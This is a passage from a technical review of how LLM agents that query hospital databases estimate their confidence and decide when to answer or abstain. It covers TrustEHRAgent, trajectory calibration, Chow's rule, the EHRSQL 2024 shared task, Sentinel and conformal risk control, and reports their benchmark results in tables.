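In ALFWorld, multiplying one model's actual success rates over the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no wrong step, but 62% of its runs had none by then. The product was too low because errors tended to cluster in the same runs.

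An agent's step confidences are often too high, and multiplying them to get a confidence for the whole run increases the error. If an agent reports 95% confidence in each of four independent steps but is right on 75% of them, the product is 81% and the true success rate is 32%, so an error of 20 percentage points per step becomes 50 points for the run. Lin and colleagues found a similar increase when a model answered chains of four mathematics or trivia questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably linked, overconfidence shifted the estimate by 47 points, while the link between errors shifted it by only 5.

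### TrustEHRAgent

Song, Jeong and Sung avoid multiplication by having a language model judge the whole run. Their system, TrustEHRAgent, answers questions about hospital databases in four stages:

1. The agent writes code to query the database, over at most ten steps. At the top of each piece of code, it rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The prompt asks for "a highly critical standard" and tells the agent to consider missing data, ambiguity and errors carried over from earlier steps.
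2. A second call to the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the question, the full run with its ratings, and the proposed answer. It rates the answer on a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 4 (very high confidence).
3. Software reads the probability that the model gives to each of the five levels, $P(S=i)$, and averages them into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

$$C=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=0}^{4} i\,P(S=i).$$

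4. The system delivers the answer if $C$ reaches a preset threshold, and otherwise refuses.

If the model gives level 4 a probability of 0.5, level 3 a probability of 0.3 and level 2 a probability of 0.2, then $C$ is (2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.825. Using only the chosen level would allow just five scores, which would make it hard to set a precise threshold.

In one test question, the agent had to say what "ac embl internl jug vein" stands for, which is an acute clot in the internal jugular veins of the neck. The agent searched a medical dictionary, then the procedure codes, then individual words from the phrase. Its ratings, rescaled to 0–1, fell from 0.90 to 0.60 to 0.40. The final confidence was 0.499, and the system refused to answer. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the agent's proposed answer was "No result found", which is clearly a failure even without a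 confidence score.

In another example, the agent correctly listed the five drugs most often prescribed after a heart complication of surgery. Its ratings were 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, and its final confidence was 0.99. Multiplying the ratings would have given 0.79 in this example and 0.22 in the abbreviation example.

Song, Jeong and Sung evaluate the system with a metric they call Hallucination-Controlled Accuracy at k%, or HCAcc@k%. For a threshold $\tau$, let $A(\tau)$ be the share of all questions that the system answers correctly, and $E(\tau)$ the share of its delivered answers that are wrong. Then

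$$\mathrm{HCAcc@}k\%=\max_{\tau}\Bigl\{A(\tau)\;:\;E(\tau)\le\frac{100-k}{100}\Bigr\}.$$

HCAcc@70% is the largest share of all questions that the system can answer correctly while at most 30% of the answers it gives are wrong.

The test used 580 questions for each of two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. Every question had a reference answer, so the test doesn't cover unanswerable questions. The researchers also added the same step ratings and second model call to two general-purpose agents, SQLAgent and PythonAgent.

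| Database and agent | No limit on errors | At most 50% wrong | At most 30% wrong | At most 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, TrustEHRAgent | 62.13% | 62.13% | 44.23% | 3.27% |
| MIMIC-III, SQLAgent | 50.25% | 50.25% | 0% | 0% |
| MIMIC-III, PythonAgent | 48.02% | 44.06% | 0% | 0% |
| eICU, TrustEHRAgent | 59.82% | 59.82% | 25.34% | 2.24% |
| eICU, SQLAgent | 40.51% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| eICU, PythonAgent | 40.51% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

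To keep its error rate within the 30% limit, TrustEHRAgent had to withhold more than a quarter of its correct answers on MIMIC-III and more than half on eICU. At the 10% limit, it delivered only about 19 correct answers on MIMIC-III and 13 on eICU. These counts are too small to estimate the true error rate precisely. On MIMIC-III, 19 correct answers leave room for at most two wrong ones under the 10% limit, and with two errors in 21 answers, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

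The zeros mean that no threshold left a group of answers with few enough errors. On eICU, even SQLAgent's and PythonAgent's most confident answers were wrong more than half the time. Song, Jeong and Sung attribute the gap between the agents to differences in reasoning and coding ability, because all three used the same confidence method. But a good confidence score should identify some reliable answers even from an agent that is right only half the time, so the method may rank answers well for some agents and poorly for others.

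HCAcc@k% is also somewhat optimistic, because it uses the best threshold for the test questions. A hospital has to choose its threshold in advance, using other questions, and would usually do worse. Like AUROC, the metric depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it doesn't measure calibration.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

A run also produces numerical data that can be used to estimate confidence without asking the model. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), a method that turns the token probabilities from a finished run into 48 features and uses them to predict whether the run succeeded.

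| Family | Features | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Changes from step to step | Largest fall in confidence between two steps |
| Position | 14 | The first and last steps | Average token confidence in the last step |
| Stability | 10 | Variation within steps | Spread of token confidence |
| Structure | 5 | Shape of the run | Number of steps, tokens per step |

Suppose the average token confidence in the four steps of a run is 0.97, 0.70, 0.92 and 0.95. The largest fall is 0.27, at the second step, which could be where the agent chose between two potassium codes. Neither the high confidence at the last step nor the average change between steps, which is close to zero, reveals this fall.

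The features go into a logistic regression,

$$C=\sigma(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf x+b),$$

where $\mathbf x$ contains the 48 features, the software learns the weights $\mathbf w$ and the constant $b$ from runs with known outcomes, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A reduced version drops features that don't help. The model is deliberately small because labelled runs are expensive to collect. With 100 to 400 runs for training, larger neural networks had higher errors and less consistent results.

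Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks, none of them medical. The table compares the reduced version with the agent's stated confidence on three of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
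| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Part of the improvement in ECE comes from fitting the scores to known outcomes. On SimpleQA, a one-parameter correction to the token confidence of the last step alone lowered the ECE to 0.071. On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC greatly improved calibration but barely improved the ranking. Its Brier score there was 0.090, which is what an agent with a 10% success rate would get by always reporting 10%. HTC probably learned mainly that the agent rarely succeeds on this benchmark.

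The researchers also trained HTC on one benchmark and tested it on another, using runs by GPT-4.1.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on the target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
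| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

Calibrators transferred well between similar sets of factual questions, such as SimpleQA and HotpotQA. From MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam, the confidence ranking carried over completely but calibration became much worse, probably because the agent succeeds much less often on the second benchmark. A hospital that adopts a calibrator trained elsewhere could face the same problem if its questions are harder. Recalibrating on local answers would restore calibration, but it would not repair a ranking that had also deteriorated, as it did on GPQA.

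A version trained on seven benchmarks did reasonably well on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA itself, but the GAIA-trained version had a better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647) and Brier score.

The five structural features were surprisingly informative on their own, reaching an AUROC of 0.783 on 3,446 runs pooled from seven benchmarks, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Both figures are probably inflated, because the features can help distinguish easy benchmarks from hard ones. HTC's AUROC did not exceed 0.82 on any single benchmark.

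*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports the test whose setting is closest to hospital databases. Three small open models answered 1,014 questions by querying Spider's general-purpose databases. The paper compares HTC with overall token probability and with a probe, a small classifier that predicts success from the model's internal state. The probe uses the average of the states at the end of each query.

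| Model | Success rate | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, HTC | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.837 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.788 |

All three methods were well calibrated after fitting, with an ECE of at most 0.055, so they differed mainly in ranking. The probe's lead fits the idea that a database agent makes its important decisions while writing queries. But Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each method on the same benchmark, so these results don't show whether any would transfer to a hospital's records.

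HTC needs token probabilities and the probe needs the model's internal state, which many commercial providers don't expose. The classifiers that Song, Ward and colleagues trained for clinical text-to-SQL need only the transcript, and can run on it after every step.

### The step number as a rival

A step's confidence score may look informative for reasons that have little to do with the agent's self-knowledge. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) lists three reasons why a step in a successful run might score higher than a step in a failed one: the task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the score may track how far the run has got. Only a score that reflects how well the attempt is going can distinguish a successful run from a failed one on the same question.

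Hathidara tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on household tasks, text games and online shopping. Without special training, its stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46, respectively. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80.

The step number predicts failure because stuck agents tend to keep going. Agents working with hospital databases show signs of this too. Song, Ward and colleagues found that on unanswerable questions about MIMIC-III, GPT-4o took an average of 3.35 steps when it made up an answer and 2.12 when it correctly declined.

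Lin and colleagues therefore compare stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the step number. After every step, they ask the agent for the probability that the whole run will succeed. Each point at which the agent gives an estimate is a checkpoint. They measure calibration with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which is the ordinary ECE computed with one entry for each checkpoint in a run. The outcome for every entry is whether the whole run succeeded.

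The table shows results for ALFWorld and for HotpotQA, where the agent combines facts from several documents in at most six steps. The gap is the average stated probability minus the success rate, so positive values mean overconfidence. For ALFWorld, "early" and "late" mean the first and last ten of the 50 possible steps.

| | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 9B | ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B |
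|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 300 | 512 | 416 |
| Success rate | 66% | 51% | 32% |
| AUROC, stated | 0.591 | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC, step number | 0.562 | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| TC-ECE, stated | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.650 |
| TC-ECE, step number | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Gap, early | −0.10 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Gap, late | +0.29 | +0.42 | +0.83 |

On ALFWorld, stated confidence was clearly worse than the step number at both ranking and calibration. On HotpotQA, it was worse at calibration and slightly better at ranking, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers fitted the step-number baseline to known outcomes but didn't adjust the stated probabilities.

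Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, did better at ranking but not at calibration on the same HotpotQA questions. Its runs were so short that the step number ranked checkpoints no better than chance (AUROC 0.495), while its stated confidence ranked them significantly better. But its TC-ECE was 0.248, twice that of the smaller Qwen model, and it was overconfident at every step.

The late overconfidence appeared in all four tests. In the published figures for Qwen on HotpotQA, it arose because the model's confidence hardly changed, although reaching the step limit was a strong sign of failure. At the first step, its average estimated probability of success was about 49%, and 66% of runs succeeded. For the 15 runs that reached the limit at the sixth step, the estimate was still about 45%, but only 13% succeeded. On ALFWorld, Llama's confidence rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to at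 least 83% in the last ten, which helps explain why its AUROC was worse than chance.

A single TC-ECE value hides this pattern because it averages over all steps, so underconfidence early in a run can cancel overconfidence late in it. Late steps also have little weight in the average because few runs reach them. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues corrected the stated probabilities with isotonic regression fitted to all the steps together, and TC-ECE fell to 0.028, but the late overconfidence barely changed. For Llama on ALFWorld, the same correction lowered TC-ECE to less than 0.001 by turning almost every estimate into the same number, with an AUROC of 0.498. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap separately for each step, along with the number of runs that reached it.

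The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model reports. On ALFWorld, the same models were underconfident about individual steps throughout the run while overconfident about the outcome. A developer who tests only one kind of estimate can't assume that the other has the same bias.

### Confidence before the run has ended

Stated confidence can predict whether a run succeeds much better at the end of the run than in the middle. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open models on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. The agents stated their confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 after 90%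 of the run. Classifiers that combined five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

The researchers attribute this mainly to changes of direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches, then rose to 85% when it found the right person's page. The early figures applied to searches the agent later abandoned. On BrowseComp, the benchmark this question comes from, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run. Before the last change of direction, confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome, but it became more informative in the steps that followed.

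The high AUROC at the last step may not carry over to hospital databases. At the end of a web search, the agent can often tell whether it has succeeded by checking that the page matches every clue, but a wrong SQL query can return a plausible number. In that respect, database work is closer to the software tasks of Kaddour and colleagues, where agents that reviewed their finished solutions could barely tell successes from failures. Database runs are also often much shorter, so the agent has fewer chances to change direction and stopping early saves fewer steps.

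## Deciding when to answer, stop or withhold

TrustEHRAgent delivers an answer only if its confidence reaches a preset threshold, but a confidence score doesn't determine what that threshold should be. If a hospital can specify how much worse a wrong answer is than a withheld one, Chow's rule gives the threshold. If it can instead specify the share of wrong answers it will accept, conformal risk control finds a threshold from past cases with known outcomes. Either way, an agent that is often wrong has to withhold a large share of its answers.

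### Chow's rule

Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost $L$ points, and a withheld answer earn nothing. If an answer is right with probability $p$, delivering it earns on average

$$p-L(1-p).$$

This is at least zero, and so at least as good as withholding, when

$$p\ge\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for $L=1$, 0.8 for $L=4$ and 0.9 for $L=9$. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who described it for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Kalai and colleagues propose using the same rule in reverse to score benchmarks. They pick the threshold $t$ first, then set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$ so that $t$ is the break-even point.

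The threshold rises slightly if abstaining earns a point when the question is unanswerable. If the chance that a question is unanswerable is $\varepsilon$, the system should answer only when $p\ge(L+\varepsilon)/(1+L)$. With $L=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the threshold is 0.82 instead of 0.80. Song, Ward and colleagues found that this correction changed none of their results by more than 0.01 points per question.

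### Why a good ranking is not enough

The earlier agent, which gave 95% confidence to its six right answers and 85% to its four wrong ones, ranked its answers perfectly. At $L=4$, however, Chow's rule delivers every answer with confidence above 80%, so the agent gains 6 points and loses 16, a worse result than refusing all ten questions. A threshold of 90% would have gained 6 points and lost none, but finding it requires answers with known outcomes, because the threshold can't be determined from the confidence scores alone.

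The calibrated agent gave 80% to five answers, four of them right, and 40% to the other five, two of them right. At $L=1$, an agent following the rule delivers only the first five and earns 3 points, while delivering all ten would earn 2. This agent ranks its answers less well than the other agent does, but the threshold works without tuning.

Chow's rule assumes that the confidence scores are the true probabilities (*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, 2021). *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the scores are inaccurate, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals. But the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020), so an inaccurate score matters only if it falls on the wrong side. With a threshold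 of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

Overconfidence does harm because it raises the scores of bad answers above the threshold. For example, when Song, Ward and colleagues' uncorrected classifier scored GPT-4o-mini answers above 0.9, only 71% of them were right. At $L=9$, giving those answers would lose an average of 1.9 points each.

### The Reliability Score

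Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, built these costs into a benchmark score for text-to-SQL systems.

| Question | What the system does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Gives the right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Abstains | 0 |
| Answerable | Gives a wrong answer | $-c$ |
| Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 |
| Unanswerable | Gives any answer | $-c$ |

The Reliability Score, RS($c$), is the average score across all questions, multiplied by 100. The penalty $c$ plays the same role as $L$ in Chow's rule, so to get a high RS(10), a system should answer only when its answer is at least 91% likely to be correct. The strictest version, RS($N$), sets the penalty to the number of questions in the test, so one mistake outweighs correct answers to all the other questions.

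A system that refuses every question gets a score equal to the percentage of questions that are unanswerable, whatever the penalty for errors. Lee and colleagues consider any score above zero good enough to deploy, since the system then does more good than harm, and they accept that refusing everything qualifies. The score for refusing everything is a better threshold than zero, because a system that can't beat it adds nothing. Half of the questions in TrustSQL's hospital section are unanswerable, so refusing everything scores 50. At a penalty of 10, the best of the paper's 14 methods scored 46.7.

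### The EHRSQL 2024 shared task

*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that used the Reliability Score as its official measure and ranked teams by RS(10). The teams had to answer 934 answerable questions and recognize 233 unanswerable ones, using a demonstration version of MIMIC-IV with 100 patients. Some of the answerable questions followed templates that did not appear in the training data, and the organizers added unanswerable questions about columns that do not exist. More than 100 people applied, and eight teams finished.

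The published scores reveal how many mistakes each team made. At the strictest penalty, every mistake lowers the score by exactly 100 points, so the number of mistakes is

$$\frac{\mathrm{RS}(0)-\mathrm{RS}(N)}{100}.$$

The winning team, from LG AI Research and the Korean university KAIST, scored 88.17 with no penalty and −711.83 with the strictest penalty, which means its system made 8 mistakes on 1,167 questions. A score of 88.17 means 1,029 correct decisions, so the system refused the remaining 130 questions, all of which were answerable. The same arithmetic gives the counts for the other teams.

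| Team | Right decisions | Answerable questions refused | Mistakes | RS(10) | RS($N$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 1,029 | 130 | 8 | 81.32 | −711.83 |
| PromptMind | 964 | 194 | 9 | 74.89 | −817.40 |
| ProbGate | 956 | 202 | 9 | 74.21 | −818.08 |
| KU-DMIS | 841 | 311 | 15 | 59.21 | −1,427.93 |
| Refusing everything | 233 | 934 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The winner scored higher than a system that refused every question, as long as the penalty for a mistake was less than the credit for about 99 right answers. Whether that is good enough depends on how the answers will be used. RS($N$) is an awkward standard for safety because it depends on the size of the test. With twice as many questions and the same error rate, the winner would have scored about −1,512.

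*LG AI Research & KAIST at EHRSQL 2024* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning method. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 5,124 training questions, only 450 of which were unanswerable. They ran the model on the unlabelled test questions, added the ones it judged unanswerable to the training data, and trained it again. Finally, they refused any question where the entropy of a single token was too high, or where the query failed or returned nothing.

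The organizers caution that learning from the test questions works well on a fixed benchmark but may not carry over to live use. A hospital could collect its users' past questions for the same purpose, as Jo and colleagues suggest, but it couldn't train on a question before someone asked it. The last filter also suits the benchmark better than a hospital, where an empty result is sometimes the right answer.

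### Log-probability thresholds against unanimous votes

Models need some kind of filter because they are poor at abstaining on their own. Al Attrach and colleagues gave a small open model 100 unanswerable questions from the shared task, and it abstained on 69. In 12 of the 31 failures, it ran a valid query but gave the result a name that did not match what the question asked for.

The teams in second and third place used quite different filters. ProbGate, described in *ProbGate at EHRSQL 2024* (Kim, Han and Kim, 2024), uses token probabilities. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo only on answerable questions, so that it always wrote a query. For each query, they averaged the ten lowest token log-probabilities, leaving out standard SQL words such as `SELECT`, which are easy to predict. They then refused the 425 questions with the lowest averages and any whose query failed to run.

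PromptMind (Gundabathula and Kolar, 2024, *PromptMind Team at EHRSQL-2024*) has GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 each write a query, and it answers only if all the query results match.

The table shows what each filter added, with counts derived from the published scores.

| System | Right decisions | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGate's model, no filter | 858 | 309 |
| Refusing the 450 lowest averages | 927 | 15 |
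| Also refusing queries that fail | 931 | 9 |
| The same, but refusing only the 425 lowest | 956 | 9 |
| GPT-4 alone | 1,033 | 56 |
| Trained GPT-3.5 alone | 1,028 | 76 |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 1,038 | 82 |
| GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 987 | 22 |
| Trained GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus | 993 | 14 |
| All three | 964 | 9 |

The two methods performed almost equally well. The vote needed three models per question but no token probabilities or threshold. ProbGate needed only one model and refused the 425 lowest-ranked of 1,167 questions. Its result is more optimistic because the team chose 425 using scores on the test set, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their settings are sensitive to new data. The rule would also need a fixed cut-off to handle questions one at a time. The token probabilities separated answerable from unanswerable questions only after the special training. In the original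 GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two groups largely overlapped.

PromptMind's best pair combined the two models that made the most mistakes on their own. Gundabathula and Kolar attribute this to GPT-3.5's special training, which gave it different errors from those of the general-purpose models. Variety among the voting models can therefore matter more than their individual accuracy. Adding GPT-4 to this pair removed 5 more mistakes but lost 29 right decisions, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one mistake matters more than keeping about six right decisions.

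TrustSQL compares two ways of deciding when to answer. In the first, a single model, GPT-3.5, wrote five queries per question and answered only if they agreed. In the second, T5, an older and smaller model with special training, answered only if its lowest token probability was above a threshold.

| TrustSQL, hospital questions | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable but answered |
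|---|---|---|---|
| T5, probability threshold | 77.6% | 26 of 934 | 65 of 934 |
| GPT-3.5, unanimous vote | 49.6% | 27 of 934 | 26 of 934 |

Without the vote, GPT-3.5 answered about 82% of answerable questions correctly and gave about 160 wrong answers. The vote removed most of the wrong answers but also about two fifths of the right ones. Its advantage over the threshold came entirely from the unanswerable questions. The two filters were tested with different models, so the comparison doesn't show which is better.

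### Sentinel

Song, Ward and colleagues add Chow's rule to a database agent without changing the agent. Their system, Sentinel, contains two text classifiers built on ModernBERT, a small language model. Both read the agent's transcript, including its reasoning, queries and results. One estimates the probability that the question is answerable, and the other the probability that the answer is right.

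To train the classifiers, the researchers cut each run into snapshots, one before the first step and one after every step, and labelled each with the outcome of the whole run. They used 6,179 EHRSQL questions on MIMIC-III for training, 2,160 for calibration and 2,101 for the final test. No question template appeared in more than one set.

Sentinel can intervene at three points:

1. Before the run, the answerability classifier reads the question alone and can refuse it immediately. The researchers set the threshold so that this check wrongly refused at most 0.5% of the answerable calibration questions. The check repeats after every step.
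2. During the run, the system can stop if the estimated probability of success falls too low. No formula gives the best threshold here, because an early estimate may be wrong about a run that would have recovered. The researchers chose the value with the highest Reliability Score on the calibration questions. This check is optional.
3. At delivery, a second model combines the classifier's score with ten measurements from the run, such as the share of queries with empty results and the lowest token probability. Isotonic regression turns the result into a calibrated probability, and the system delivers the answer only if this reaches $L/(1+L)$.

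One question was about the prescriptions a patient had received "in another department", but the database does not record departments for prescriptions. The agent spent seven steps searching the patient's prescriptions, admissions, procedures and diagnoses before it abstained. From the start, the classifier estimated a chance below 0.1% that the question was answerable, so abstaining at the first check would have avoided all seven steps.

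### How much Sentinel gained

Song, Ward and colleagues report the Reliability Score in points per question, without multiplying by 100. Only 3% of the test questions were unanswerable, so an agent that refused every question would score 0.03. The table gives the results for $L=1$, without early stopping.

| Agent | Accuracy of answers without Sentinel | Score without | Score with | Gain over refusing everything (95% interval) |
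|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.21 (0.11 to 0.31) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.27) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 22% | −0.46 | 0.10 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.14) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.08) |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.7% | −0.46 | 0.04 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |

Sentinel raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's delivered answers from 54% to 69% but reduced coverage from 84% to 55%. Out of 1,000 questions, the agent alone would give about 454 right answers and 386 wrong ones. With Sentinel, it would give about 380 right and 170 wrong. The filter removes nearly three wrong answers for each right one it loses, which is useful, but almost a third of the remaining answers are still wrong. This error rate is acceptable only if the harm from a wrong answer is not much greater than the benefit of a right one.

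At higher stakes, Sentinel refuses nearly everything. At $L=9$, GPT-4o scored −3.02 alone and 0.03 with Sentinel, but refusing every question, which needs no classifier, would also have scored 0.03. The calibrated confidence exceeded 0.9 on only three test questions. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better at $L=4$, where it answered 17% of questions with 86% accuracy, but no agent clearly outperformed refusing everything at either value of $L$.

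This is the right behaviour for these agents, as much because of their low accuracy as because of the quality of the confidence estimate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 94 of 100 questions correctly in the M3 test. If it had a calibrated confidence of 94% in every answer, it would deliver all of them under Chow's rule at $L=9$ and earn 0.40 points per question. All five agents in the Sentinel study use models from 2024 or early 2025, although the paper appeared in October 2026, so the results don't show how much a current agent would have to withhold.

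The results also don't show that Sentinel would help a better agent as much. The transcript added most for agents whose failures are easy to see. For Qwen, the AUROC for predicting correctness rose from 0.74 with the question alone to 0.92 at delivery, and Sentinel identified a group of answers, covering 21% of all questions, that was 68% accurate. For GPT-4o, the AUROC rose only from 0.71 to 0.76, because its failed runs look much like its successful ones. Song, Ward and colleagues expect the signal to fade as agents improve and make fewer visible errors.

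### Which checks mattered, and which labels

Nearly all of the gain comes from applying Chow's rule at delivery. For GPT-4o-mini at $L=1$, refusing unanswerable questions raised the score from −0.02 to −0.01, and the delivery check raised it to 0.21. Refusing unanswerable questions would matter more if the test had more of them. When the researchers reweighted the test so that a third of the questions were unanswerable, this check supplied about half of GPT-4o's improvement.

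But the unanswerable questions in this test are easy to spot. Those in the training set come from about 16 short templates, and a simple word-count method given only the question reaches an AUROC of 0.955. Real unanswerable questions will probably be harder to recognize.

Early stopping cut GPT-4o's steps by 13% at $L=1$ with no drop in score, and GPT-4o-mini's by 28% with a 0.01 drop in score. The reduction reached 70% at higher stakes, but only because the system would have withheld almost every answer anyway.

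The size of the gains also depends on how answers are graded. EHRSQL's official test requires an exact match between results, so it can reject "90" when the reference is "90.0". Song, Ward and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers that failed the exact match, which changed the grade of a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's own answers from wrong to right. Under exact matching, the accuracy of GPT-4o's delivered answers at $L=1$ falls from 69% to 52%, and its gain over refusing everything shrinks from 0.21 to 0.03.

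The judge's total is probably closer to the truth. Two of the researchers rechecked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with each other on 93. They marked 40 of the 100 answers as right, and the judge marked 38. However, its verdicts differed from theirs on 24 answers, and the totals were close only because its errors nearly cancelled out.

### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

A hospital may find it easier to state a limit on errors than a price for them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a general method for turning such a limit into a threshold. Applied to an agent that can withhold answers, it works as follows:

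1. Collect $n$ questions that the agent has answered, each with a confidence score and a label that marks the answer as right or wrong.
2. For each possible threshold $\gamma$, count $W(\gamma)$, the wrong answers that the system would deliver.
3. Use the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{W(\gamma)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance that a new question leads to a wrong delivered answer.

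With 99 cases and a limit of 10%, $W+1$ can be at most 10, so at most 9 wrong answers may pass. In practice, one sorts the answers from most to least confident and stops just before the tenth wrong one. With 300 cases and a limit of 6.5%, at most 18 may pass, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) calculates for a similar rule.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is also wrong. It matters most when there are few cases. With fewer than 9, no threshold can meet a 10% limit, so the system has to withhold every answer. A 1% limit requires at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99, none of the delivered answers may be wrong.

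The method assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, in the sense that the labelled questions and the new one were equally likely to come in any order (exchangeability). With 99 labelled questions, each of the 100 questions is therefore equally likely to be the new one. If a threshold lets through at most 10 wrong answers among all 100, the chance of delivering a wrong answer to the new question is at most 10%.

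The assumption fails if people start asking different questions, if the agent changes, or if another hospital adopts the threshold. The confidence model must also stay fixed during calibration, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) specifies, so the labelled cases must be separate from its training cases.

Unlike Chow's rule, this method doesn't need calibrated probabilities and works with any score. If the score ranks answers badly, the system still stays within the limit but has to withhold more correct answers.

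### What the conformal guarantee covers

The limit holds on average over many possible sets of labelled cases (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A hospital has only one set, so its actual rate may be above or below the limit. With 99 cases and a 10% limit, the rate would typically be between about 7% and 13%.

The limit also applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system refuses. At $L=1$, GPT-4o-mini with Sentinel delivered answers to 38% of questions, and 27% of those answers were wrong. That is about 10% of all questions, so the system would roughly meet a 10% limit even though more than a quarter of the answers users received were wrong.

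Limiting the error rate among delivered answers is harder. Raising the threshold can never add a wrong answer, but it can remove a right one. If one of three delivered answers is wrong and a higher threshold removes a right one, the error rate rises from 33% to 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail badly for measures that may rise in this way. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a guarantee that covers this case but is looser. How much looser depends on how far the threshold moves when one labelled case is left out, and it usually moves little if the confidence score ranks answers well.

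*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that a model whose ordinary error rate is well above the limit must withhold many answers, whatever threshold is used. In the Sentinel test, GPT-4o alone gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions. To meet a 10% limit, it would have to withhold answers to 29% of the questions even with a perfect confidence score, and many more with a realistic one.

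The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Liu and colleagues calibrated text-to-SQL systems to a 10% risk limit, using labels that count a query as correct if it returns the expected result on one database. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the measured risk was 9.8% by those labels but 20.0% when the researchers compared results on several databases. Calibrating with the stricter labels lowered the risk to 9.7%, but the share of questions the system answered fell by 17 percentage points.

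## Using uncertainty to choose the next step

Withholding a doubtful answer protects the user from an error but leaves the question unanswered. An agent that is still working can instead ask the user what they meant, search more tables, check a result or hand the question to a person. The best choice depends on why the agent is uncertain and how much each action would help, and the agent can't learn either from a single confidence score.

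### One question, four reasons for doubt

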